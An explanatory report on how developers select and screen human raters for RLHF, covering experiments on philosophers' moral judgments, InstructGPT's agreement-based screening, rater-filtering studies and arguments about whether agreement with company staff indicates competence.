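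Philosophers also disagree about whether ethics should be held to the standard of medicine. Cowley, in *A new rejection of moral expertise*, describes two camps. One rejects moral expertise, usually because ethical disagreements are so hard to resolve. The other replies that science is the wrong model and that ethics may have its own kind of expertise. *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* argues, on grounds of autonomy and democracy, that philosophers should not want other people to defer to them. That is a reason for developers to be careful about giving philosophers the last word, even if philosophers have better judgment.

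### Whether philosophers resist irrelevant influences

Researchers can detect some bad judgments without knowing the right answer, as Hodgson did by serving judges the same wine three times. According to Tobia et al., philosophers' intuitions count as expert only if they differ from other people's and are less affected by irrelevant influences. The order in which people read two cases is an obvious influence to test.

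Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of moral dilemmas affects how professional philosophers and two comparison groups judge them. In one pair of cases, taken from the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. People who read Push first tended to condemn the push and then rate the switch as equally bad. Among those who read Switch first, only about half gave the two cases the same rating. The order effect was about as large for philosophers as for the other groups.

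The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read Switch first, but only 46% if they had read Push first. When two pairs of cases were ordered to move opinion the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with doctorates who specialized or claimed competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

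Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophers' skill lay partly in finding principles to justify verdicts they had already reached. This closely resembles what Lind calls rationalization. If Schwitzgebel is right, a philosopher's written explanation could be excellent even when the order in which she read the cases had determined her verdict.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give expertise a better chance to make a difference. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. As well as trolley cases, participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so both would save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", and others how many would "die". The study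 also used a similar story about a nuclear accident, and the table combines the two.

| What the researchers varied | Group | Result with one version | Result with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Philosophers | "Die": 79% chose the gamble | "Saved": 32% chose it |
| Wording | Other academics | "Die": 83% chose the gamble | "Saved": 43% chose it |
| Order of the trolley cases | Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | Switch first: 26% rated the cases equally | Switch second: 56% did |
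| Order of the trolley cases | All other philosophers | Switch first: 42% rated the cases equally | Switch second: 52% did |

The study found no sign that the specialists did better than other philosophers. They seem to have done worse, but the comparison included only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases as the other half, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much.

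One of the 2012 results did not replicate. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62% after reading it second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles, which is mixed.

### Replies to the experiments

The wording may have given participants a reason to change their answers. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 will die" that at least 600 will. On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain program when the wording is about people saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether participants read it first or second, but participants' answers to the second story moved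 toward their answers to the first. Experts on such experiments would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

*Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* argues more broadly that any plausible version of the argument from order effects leads to an untenable conclusion. Perception shows order effects too, and nobody thinks that is a reason to stop trusting our eyes. People might also learn something from the first case that reasonably changes their view of the second. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to dismiss moral judgment altogether. But a vendor that charges more for philosophers needs to know whether order affects their judgments less than other people's, and in these cases it did not.

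Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the philosophers whether they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect before the study. The order of the scenarios affected the 40% who said yes no less than it affected the others. These philosophers may have misjudged how stable their opinions were, but in that case a developer couldn't find philosophers with stable opinions by asking them.

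*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports a larger set of tests, with results slightly more favorable to philosophers. Moral philosophers and laypeople judged five scenarios, each designed to reveal a different effect of wording. Overall, the wording influenced both groups, and the effect was smaller among the philosophers, but not significantly so. In one scenario, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the philosophers showed no significant effect. Wiegmann accepts that this result would no longer be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios, though he would bet that it holds up. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that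 nobody can predict which ones without testing.

The experiments are relevant to rating because raters judge several short cases in quick succession. Philosophers seldom do this in their normal work, so critics can fairly say that the experiments may reveal little about that work. A philosopher working as a rater might judge the daughter's letter differently after a request to defraud a widow than after a request for help with an ordinary will. The developer can easily reduce this problem by varying the order of the cases from rater to rater, whatever degrees the raters have.

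### What philosophers did for MoReBench

Philosophers' training may be more useful for listing considerations than for giving verdicts. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI models, used philosophers this way. The team wanted people with a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience, and recruited 53. Of these, 64.2% had doctorates, including law degrees, and the rest had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. Almost three-quarters were men, and more than four-fifths came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

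The experts wrote rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each. They weighted every criterion from −3, for a flaw that would ruin an answer, to +3, for an essential feature. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has to decide whether to continue to the summit for medical research, although his most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns credit for weighing the research against the climber's safety and for reaching a clear conclusion either way. It loses credit for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with a companion.

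The instructions required experts to avoid relying on any moral theory and to choose criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever side they took. A second expert then reviewed each rubric, adding missing considerations and removing any claim that a substantial portion of moral philosophers would reject, and the research team reviewed the result. Some contestable opinions remained. For example, an answer loses three points under the Himalayan rubric if it calls one option universally correct, although someone could reasonably hold that a leader must always put a sick climber first.

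To check the rubrics, the team also had two experts independently mark whether answers from three AI models met the criteria for 100 dilemmas. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.75 out of a possible 1, so the criteria were fairly clear. Experts then wrote poor, middling and good reasoning about 30 dilemmas, and the rubrics distinguished the three levels. Other experts wrote good reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of good reasoning scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, whereas an answer key that recorded verdicts would have marked one of the two wrong in every dilemma.

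This is strong evidence that people can mark moral reasoning without marking the conclusion, but weaker evidence that the markers need a doctorate. Experts wrote and reviewed the rubrics and supplied the examples of good reasoning, so the checks mainly show that experts agree about what good reasoning looks like. Rawls thought normal intelligence was enough for a competent judge, and the checks leave open whether other people could have done the work as well.

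A developer could find out by asking ten philosophers and ten care workers to write separate criteria for answers to the daughter's request. Older people whose relatives had pressed them for property could then read the combined list, without knowing who wrote each criterion, and mark the ones an answer should never miss. The philosophers might be better at explaining why a signature is not always consent, while the care workers might be more likely to know that a confused man will sometimes agree with whoever is in the room.

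## What screening changes in the ratings and in the model

A screening test affects a model's users only if raters who pass it judge differently from raters who never took it. OpenAI came close to checking this when it hired a second group of raters for InstructGPT.

### OpenAI's unscreened raters

The second group came from the same vendors but took no screening test. They evaluated the models but supplied no training data, because OpenAI wanted to know whether people who hadn't helped train InstructGPT would like it too. Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points) and the unscreened raters 77.3% (± 1.3).

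The 4.7-point gap is more than twice the combined margin of error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The screened raters agreed less with one another than the unscreened raters did, which is odd because they were chosen partly for agreement with the researchers, but the cutoff was not very demanding. Two raters who each match the researchers on 75% of two-way choices will match each other on only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²) if they depart from the researchers independently. If the unscreened raters agreed with the researchers about as often as with one another, a typical one would have passed the ranking test anyway.

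These figures don't show that screening lowered agreement. OpenAI didn't assign people to the groups at random, and its vendors had already selected the people in both. The groups may also have ranked different answers, since Ouyang and colleagues don't specify which answers each percentage covers. If the screened raters' figure came from training data, they were mostly comparing several answers from one model and had been told to put helpfulness first. The unscreened raters were comparing answers from different models, which are probably easier to tell apart.

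Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better ratings. Raters who always chose the longer answer would agree perfectly. With the letter about the father's house, raters who missed the word "before" might all choose the warm, effective version, while raters who noticed it might disagree about how much the secrecy matters.

Screened and unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by similar margins. This is good evidence that the model didn't appeal only to people who had passed the test, but it is weak evidence about moral judgment. GPT-3 was more likely to miss the user's instruction entirely, which any attentive reader can see. Only about 26 of the 3,196 test prompts (0.8%) asked for a moral judgment. If the unscreened raters had reversed their choice on all of those, the overall result would have moved by less than a percentage point.

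OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted the preferences of raters left out of their training 69.6% of the time. Those raters apparently belonged to the same screened team, so the result shows only that a model trained on some screened raters can predict the preferences of others. Ouyang and colleagues report no such test on the unscreened group, and they had no rankings from that group to train a second reward model.

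The finished model's behavior suggests that the instructions raters are given may matter more than how they are selected. OpenAI had looked for raters who were good at spotting harm, yet InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. One would expect this from a model whose raters had put helpfulness first, however they were selected.

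### Where screening did raise agreement

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result on Amazon Mechanical Turk, from a study in which both groups did the same task. The researchers first asked 200 experienced workers to judge three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary was also in the article. Workers qualified if they differed from the researchers' answers at most once and passed an attention check. Twenty-six qualified, and 12 of them later finished ten longer tasks.

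In the final task, workers compared summaries for shared information. The eight screened workers who completed it had an agreement score of 0.534, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Among 276 unscreened workers, the score was 0.080.

Much of the difference probably came from excluding people who weren't reading. Sixty-two of the original 200 failed the attention check, which told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Leaving them out raised average agreement in the first round from 0.25 to 0.41. OpenAI's vendors may already have removed most such people, which would explain why OpenAI's own test had no similar effect.

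The screened workers' agreement with one another didn't establish that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, but the margin of error ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

### Who is lost when low agreement counts as low quality

A developer that removes raters for low agreement may lose careful people along with careless ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how often individual raters agreed with the majority's labels. In one dataset, about a third of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative had very low agreement. In another, 27 of the 82 people who judged whether comments expressed disgust scored below 0.3. Some of these raters may have misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, but it would be surprising if a third of all raters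 had.

In the first dataset, white raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.2 would remove about 20% of the white raters and 26% of the Black raters. In a pool that began with equal numbers of each, the cutoff would remove nearly a quarter of the raters but change the racial mix only a little, to about 52% white. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant, although moderates agreed with the majority slightly more than liberals or conservatives did.

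In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against equating agreement with quality. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, selected from nearly 31,000 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that agreement statistics reward researchers for removing people who disagree. They also describe workers who try to guess "what the requester wants" because they fear losing their pay. Either practice would raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

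In one cited study, changing the makeup of a hypothetical jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic. These were presumably the more disputed cases.

Detailed guidelines can also produce high agreement, so Munir and colleagues overstate their case when they say that it requires eliminating the people or labels that diverge. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, agreement beyond chance was 0.78 among people who had read detailed guidelines and no more than 0.20 in the other groups. The review by Munir and colleagues also sorts papers by theme and doesn't measure how many dissenting raters researchers remove.

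In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured what filtering does to a dataset. They needed data that still included the raters its makers had judged careless, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people had judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the makers had marked 19 of these raters as low-quality. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers had answered 16 questions about their work, and the makers had marked 40 of the workers.

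The team scored every rater with three common methods that infer quality from people's answers alone. They then removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time, and compared the remaining answers with those of the raters whom the makers had considered genuine. On the safety data, two methods did slightly better than removing nobody at identifying careless raters, but only while they removed few people, ideally 2–4%. On the workers' survey, none ever did better than removing nobody. With all three methods, removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answer away from the genuine raters' average and generally narrowed the range of opinion. Since 15–19% of the raters were supposedly careless, a developer that stopped at 5% would leave most of them in.

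The methods did badly because careless raters answered less randomly than the methods' designers had assumed. Most of them answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Agreement scores can favor raters who do this. Suppose each honest rater independently answers "harmless" 80% of the time on a set of disputed texts. Two honest raters will agree on 68% of the texts (0.8² + 0.2²), but someone who always clicks "harmless" without reading will agree with each of them on 80%.

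These results come from only two datasets, and the datasets' makers may have marked some raters wrongly, although they relied on more than the raters' answers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *DICES Dataset* that they removed raters from the safety data for reasons such as spending suspiciously little time or giving every conversation the same label. This rule was sensible, but it removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women. If more of the men were rushing, the rule was fair to them, but a developer that wanted a balanced team would have to recruit replacements.

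### Telling carelessness from dissent

*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) divides people who depart from the majority into spammers, people who make occasional mistakes and people who interpret the text differently, and recommends keeping only the last group. Dismissing people for occasional mistakes seems harsh, since nearly everyone makes them, but the paper is right to distinguish carelessness from a different reading.

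Repeated items can help distinguish careful dissenters from careless raters. Suppose a developer shows a rater 20 comparisons twice, some weeks apart. A careful dissenter who makes the same choice 90% of the time has about a 96% chance of repeating at least 16 of her choices, compared with 0.6% for someone who clicks at random. The developer should also swap the positions of the two answers the second time, because a rater who always clicks on the left will then choose the opposite answer every time. The table shows the results to expect from different raters.

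| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Same choice after a swap | Time spent | Easy questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | About 50% | Half the time | Short | Gets half right |
| Always clicks on the left | About 50% | Never | Short | Gets about half right |
| Pastes each task into a chatbot | Often high | Usually | Can look normal | Gets them right |
| Reads carefully and disagrees | Low on disputed items | Usually | Normal | Gets them right |

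One worker who passed the first round for Zhang and colleagues usually submitted scores sooner than most people could have finished the article. Removing that worker raised the group's agreement from 0.396 to 0.454. Response times were much less useful in the unscreened group. Keeping only the 25 workers who had spent long enough and completed at least three tasks barely raised agreement, perhaps because people can leave a page open without reading it.

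A developer can also look for dissenters who agree with one another. Two people who click at random on two options will match about half the time, but two people who share an unusual view will match more often. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. As those items became more common, standard methods failed to capture the minority's opinions. Their method estimates a separate right answer for each group. Its estimates of each rater's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a widely used method that assumes one right answer.

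The simulation favored the method because it assumed that members of a group always agree when they are paying attention. The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, find groups from the ratings alone. They sorted 11 people who had labeled posts in Nigerian Pidgin into three groups according to how often they agreed. But people who all click "neutral" will form a group too, so the developer still needs to check that a group's members were reading.

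None of these checks reliably catches a rater who uses a chatbot. A chatbot's answers are fairly consistent, and they may match the answer key better than most people's. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts'. An agreement cutoff could therefore keep someone who pastes every task into a chatbot and remove someone who reads closely and disagrees. To tell them apart, a developer would have to watch people work or question them in person.

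### How the choice of raters reaches the model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closest to tracing an effect from raters to models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and the model trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than the one trained on men's. The model trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives'.

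The differences are modest, and which results count as better depends on the judge. Here the judge was another AI model, whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberals. Members of each group also agreed only weakly with one another (0.33 to 0.44), so each model learned a mixture of views.

How the team handled disagreement seemed to matter more. A model trained on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than one trained on the majority's verdict for each answer. But there were 5,475 toxicity ratings and only 1,761 answers, so the first model had about three times as many labels, and some or all of its advantage could come from that rather than from keeping dissenting ratings. A fairer test would give both models the same number of labels.

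Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, offer a cleaner comparison, though with simpler models that label text for hate or emotion. They trained some models on majority labels and others to predict each rater's answers separately. On seven tasks, the second group predicted the majority label as well as or better than the first. Its predictions also showed which texts raters were likely to disagree about. Developers therefore don't have to discard dissenting ratings to predict what most raters think.

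### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody can learn the effect of screening by comparing InstructGPT with Anthropic's early model, whose raters faced no agreement filter, because the two companies also used different models, prompts and instructions. A developer could isolate the effect by assigning several thousand applicants from one vendor at random to four rules:

- Accept everyone.
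- Remove only careless people, using repeated items and easy questions.
- Remove careless people and anyone who agrees with the staff less than 75% of the time.
- Remove careless people and anyone who misses too many planted facts, such as the word "before" in the daughter's request.

The developer would form ten teams of 40 from the people accepted under each rule, since a single team might be unusual by chance. All the teams would rank the same answers with the same instructions and pay. The developer would then train one reward model on each team's rankings, starting each from the same language model.

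Scoring the reward models on moral cases is the hard part, because using the staff's preferences would favor the teams chosen for agreeing with the staff, and using one team's preferences would favor that team. Lawyers for the elderly and people whose relatives have pressed them for property could write the cases instead, if none of them had rated answers or worked for the developer.

A reward model produces only numbers, so the cases should test whether those numbers respond to morally important facts. One pair could be a secret and an open version of the daughter's request, which differ only in whether her brother sees the papers first. Let A be the letter and B the offer to draft a note proposing a family meeting. The test score is

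[r(A) − r(B) in the open version] − [r(A) − r(B) in the secret version].

If the letter leads by 1.0 in the open version and by 0.2 in the secret one, the score is 0.8. The reward model still rates the letter higher in both, but secrecy has reduced its lead. The people who write the cases therefore need to assume only that secrecy counts at least slightly against the letter, and don't have to decide which answer is better. People who disagree about the verdict could mostly accept that assumption. The same calculation can reveal prejudice, because the score should be close to zero when only the daughter's surname changes.

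For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% of cases, a developer would need about 1,100 cases for each of the two models, or fewer if both models judged the same cases.

If teams screened only for carelessness did as well as teams that had also met the 75% cutoff, the cutoff would have added nothing to the model's moral sensitivity. If the cutoff improved the scores, that would show that people who agree with the staff notice more, at least in these cases. A developer could run the same experiment on people who write rubrics. Each team would write criteria for the same requests, a single AI judge would apply them all, and the developer could count how many teams mentioned the brother.

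## Whether agreement with the developer is the right thing to select for

A developer may be right to reject candidates for disagreeing with its staff, depending on what it wants raters for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, a rater judges answers as she thinks the developer's staff would, because they don't have time to judge thousands themselves. If they later decide she got one wrong, they can overrule her. In the evidence role, she tells the staff something they don't know, such as whether an answer is harmful or whether people in her community would find it offensive, so they would be irrational to ignore her just because they disagree. In the authority role, raters represent the public and have some right to settle a question, whether or not they know more about it than the staff.

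| Role | Whom to select | How to check their work | A question that suits the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the staff's judgments | Compare them with the staff's answer key or with one another | Which answer best fits company policy? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Compare them with one another | Given what you know, is this answer true? |
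| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community, or people who know its views well | Use neither an answer key nor agreement among raters | Would most people find this offensive? |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Use neither an answer key nor agreement among raters | Should the model be able to write this? |

Agreement is the wrong check for the last two rows because raters who faithfully represent a divided public will disagree. Coyne thinks a developer cannot combine extension with authority, since removing people who disagree with the staff destroys the independence that representatives need. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters cannot aim at both the staff's opinion and the truth unless the two match.

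### How well the roles fit OpenAI and Anthropic

Coyne reads InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension. He relies on a passage in which Ouyang and colleagues say "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They explain that they wrote the raters' instructions and answered the raters' questions about borderline cases. Hiring raters who agreed with the researchers fits this reading well.

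But Ouyang and colleagues say in the same discussion that the model also follows the preferences of the raters, who often disagreed with one another, and of the customers whose prompts OpenAI used. The instructions for the final evaluations also left room for raters' own views. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them.

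Coyne criticizes OpenAI's instruction to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could not tell from this whether to follow company policy, her own conscience or her community's standards. When judging the letter that asks a forgetful father to sign over his house, one rater might consider what OpenAI wanted and another what was right. The reward model would then learn from both rankings as if the raters had answered the same question. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters often disagree.

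He reads Anthropic's 2022 project as a case of evidence, since Bai and colleagues mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. He also takes Anthropic's selection of raters by their writing as a sign that it wanted people who could think about complex questions.

Anthropic's other choices fit this reading less well. Its staff discussed difficult cases with the raters on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' own judgment, though perhaps unavoidably. Anthropic also judged sample replies in its detailed instructions. It called one "a terrible response" that raters should never reward, because the assistant had quoted an exact air fare that it could not have known.

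Anthropic also had practical reasons for not using an answer key. Bai and colleagues explain that the usual comparison with staff answers was hard to adapt to open-ended conversations, and that they expected to find better checks later. To test their reward models against "some independent standard", they used comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had prepared for an earlier project, so the standard was independent of the raters but still came from the company. A reward model chose the expected reply 86% of the time, compared with a reported average of 75% for people.

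It is also unclear what the raters' choices were evidence of. If Anthropic wanted to know what the public considered harmful, its select group was a poor sample, since none of the 28 members who answered a survey was 55 or older. Coyne's labels therefore describe the two companies' hiring more accurately than how they guided the work afterward.

### The case for selecting by agreement

If a chatbot helps a daughter take her father's house, people will blame the company that built it, not the contractor who ranked the letter first. A company that must answer for its product can reasonably insist on making the decisions. Coyne adds that if a developer treats its raters as independent experts, it has an excuse not to interfere, and nobody may end up responsible. He also thinks a company has a legitimate interest in how its model talks to customers. This argument is strongest for style, such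 as whether the model should sound excited or formal.

Users also benefit when raters apply the same policy. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares raters with judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. Legal precedents develop slowly and other courts can correct them, but a rater's choices can affect millions of conversations as soon as the company releases the model. Buyl and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's published comparisons and a safety dataset from Peking University, and found that raters had too much room for judgment and frequently used it arbitrarily. OpenAI had only one person rank most sets of answers, so without a common policy, the model's handling of an unusual request could depend on which of about 40 people saw it.

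Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to show that their method could fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular use. They said openly that they were not claiming the researchers, raters or customers were "the right source of preferences".

If the purpose is extension, a test of agreement is a valid way to select raters. An employer that wants people to apply its policies can reasonably compare their answers to sample cases with its own. The best candidate may even think the staff are wrong. If she considers the daughter's letter disgraceful but correctly predicts that the staff will prefer it, she can extend their judgment as well as somebody who likes the letter. Passing therefore shows that a person can share or predict the company's verdicts, but not that she is morally competent, and a company that wants only extension need not claim otherwise.

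However, OpenAI also wanted raters who were sensitive to different groups and good at spotting harm, and the defense of extension doesn't show that the test was valid for those aims.

Developers also have less need than they did in 2022 to hire people to extend the staff's preferences to new cases. Coyne points out that in Constitutional AI, the staff express their preferences by choosing principles, which a model then applies. A developer may still want people to check that the model has understood the principles. But if it hopes they will notice something the principles left out, it should not screen out those who disagree with the staff.

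### What the agreement of chosen raters is worth

Suppose a van hits a parked car and drives away, and an insurer needs to know whether the van was red or blue. The insurer has no initial reason to favor either color. Ten neighbors saw the accident, and each has an 80% chance of being right about the color, independently of the others. If the insurer asks one of them at random and she says the van was red, the chance that it was red rises from 50% to 80%.

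Now suppose that the car's owner, who already thinks the van was red, chooses the witness instead. He asks the ten neighbors one after another until he finds a man who agrees with him. If the van was red, he was almost certain to find one. If it was blue, he still had an 89% chance, because at least one of the ten would probably have been mistaken. This witness is as honest as the woman and saw the accident just as well, but his statement raises the chance that the van was red only from 50% to 53%, because the owner would probably have found someone who agreed whatever the color.

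In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen calls this mistake "bootstrapped corroboration". In Nguyen's example, a person who believes in the Paleo diet trusts certain people because they believe in it too, then takes their agreement as support. Their agreement should count for much less than usual, even if each of them reached the belief independently. Rawls refused to define competent judges by their verdicts for much the same reason.

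Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a different way to lose independence: a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. OpenAI's candidates may not have been like this, as they could have thought carefully and reached the researchers' answers by themselves. But the company still made their later agreement with the researchers more likely by hiring them for agreeing.

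Nguyen accepts an argument by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey that agreement can be valuable even when people have not formed their views independently. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have not analyzed the data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the climate specialists who have, so their agreement is still some evidence. A candidate who agrees with a company because she wants a job has no such reason to trust the company's views.

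A rater selected for agreeing with the developer may still disagree on new cases, so her agreement there can provide some support for the staff's judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that she agrees with the staff on 95% of the cases where they are right and 85% of those where they are wrong. If someone initially thought the staff were equally likely to be right or wrong about the daughter's letter, her agreement should raise the chance that they were right to only 53%. Her disagreement should raise the chance that they were wrong to 75%. Dissent from a person chosen for agreement therefore deserves attention, but in the extension role, the staff can overrule her without asking why she disagreed.

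Hiring more raters selected for agreeing with the developer's staff would not help much. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right under certain conditions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that these include the members judging independently and being more likely to be right than wrong. With 41 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all 41 share the staff's opinion, and the staff are right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

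*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that members can differ in ability, as long as the average member is right more than half the time. It describes independence as perhaps the hardest condition to relax, because people under a common influence tend to vote together. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with its staff may therefore gain some accuracy from each rater but lose much of the benefit of having many. OpenAI didn't put most comparisons to a vote, but its reward model learned from all of them together, so errors that many raters shared could reinforce one another.

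These objections apply when the developer cites its raters' approval as evidence that its views are right or its model is safe, but not when it uses raters only to extend its views. The argument from responsibility even gives the developer a reason to want independent evidence. A company's directors are responsible for its accounts, but shareholders would learn little from an auditor the directors had chosen for agreeing with them.

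### Whether agreement on clear cases can select for competence

A developer might want raters to follow its staff's preferences when the staff want to identify real harm. Coyne accepts this combination of extension and evidence, but he says the developer should then choose raters who are good at recognizing harm rather than raters attuned to the staff.

Agreement with the staff could help identify such people if the test used clear cases. Suppose a letter falsely tells the father that the law requires him to give his daughter the house. A lawyer for the elderly, a care worker and a libertarian who distrusts interference in families would all object. A candidate who gives the staff's answer is then agreeing with people of very different views, not just with the company.

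Each test case should contain a fact that is hard to notice but makes the right answer clear once noticed. Suppose half of the candidates are perceptive and have a 90% chance of spotting each hidden falsehood, while the others have a 50% chance. If candidates must spot at least eight out of ten to pass, about 94% of those who pass will be perceptive. If the falsehoods are so obvious that the two groups spot them 99% and 95% of the time, nearly everyone will pass, and only about 50% of those who pass will be perceptive. Testing whether candidates agree with the developer about murder requests would have the same problem.

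A candidate who passes the harder test has shown that she notices relevant considerations, which should also help her with disputed cases, but not that she weighs them well. Coyne thinks that where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the question, the evidence role is inappropriate, and either the developer or representatives of the public should decide. Someone who believes that moral questions have right answers regardless of what people think could object that a good judge's opinion is still evidence. But the developer would have no independent way to check whose opinion to trust, as McGrath pointed out about moral experts. Nguyen calls an area without such a check a "cognitive island" and suggests that morality may be one.

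Coyne proposes dividing the rater's work into separate questions and choosing the rater's role in each. For the daughter's request, perceptive raters could describe the father's situation, and the company could decide how formal the reply should be. Whether the model should write the letter would be a third question, for the company or a representative group. A cutoff for agreement with the staff would make sense for tone, but it would do harm if it also removed people who had noticed the word "before".

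The developer can also remove unreliable raters without using its staff's opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings are not real preferences, because people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. They analyzed two RLHF datasets and tried removing raters whose answers were highly inconsistent. The majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts may have changed just because fewer raters remained. But like a test with repeated items, this method can keep a careful rater who disagrees with the staff.

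### Presenting the company's views as independent judgment

Coyne calls it misattribution when a company's public account of its raters does not match how it used them. Suppose the father loses his house and a journalist asks why the model wrote the letter. The company replies that raters with good judgment about harm had preferred such letters. If it had hired those raters because they agreed with its staff, the staff's judgment shaped the result, but the reply makes the raters seem responsible. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from other philosophers. Buyl and colleagues warn of a similar process, "alignment-washing", which gives a false impression of ethical compliance.

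Coyne describes this as a risk without accusing any particular company. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT does fairly well by his standard. Its description of the raters as sensitive to different groups could mislead someone who read no further, but the paper also discloses the agreement test and states whose preferences the model followed. Bai and colleagues also disclosed that their "independent standard" came from Anthropic's earlier work.

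Outsiders can also misdescribe a company's method by accident. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that OpenAI selected raters who had a high rate of agreement with each other, but according to Ouyang and colleagues, the test measured agreement with the researchers. The mistake makes raters who matched the company's answers appear to have reached a consensus of their own.

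Lodoen and Orchard also observe that a chatbot's text can seem "almost-authorless", because users cannot find out who the raters were or what they believed. A user may take the model's advice as neutral good sense even if the company has never described it that way. Developers could reduce this confusion by publishing who wrote the answer key, how many candidates they rejected for disagreeing with it, and what they did when raters disagreed with it after being hired.
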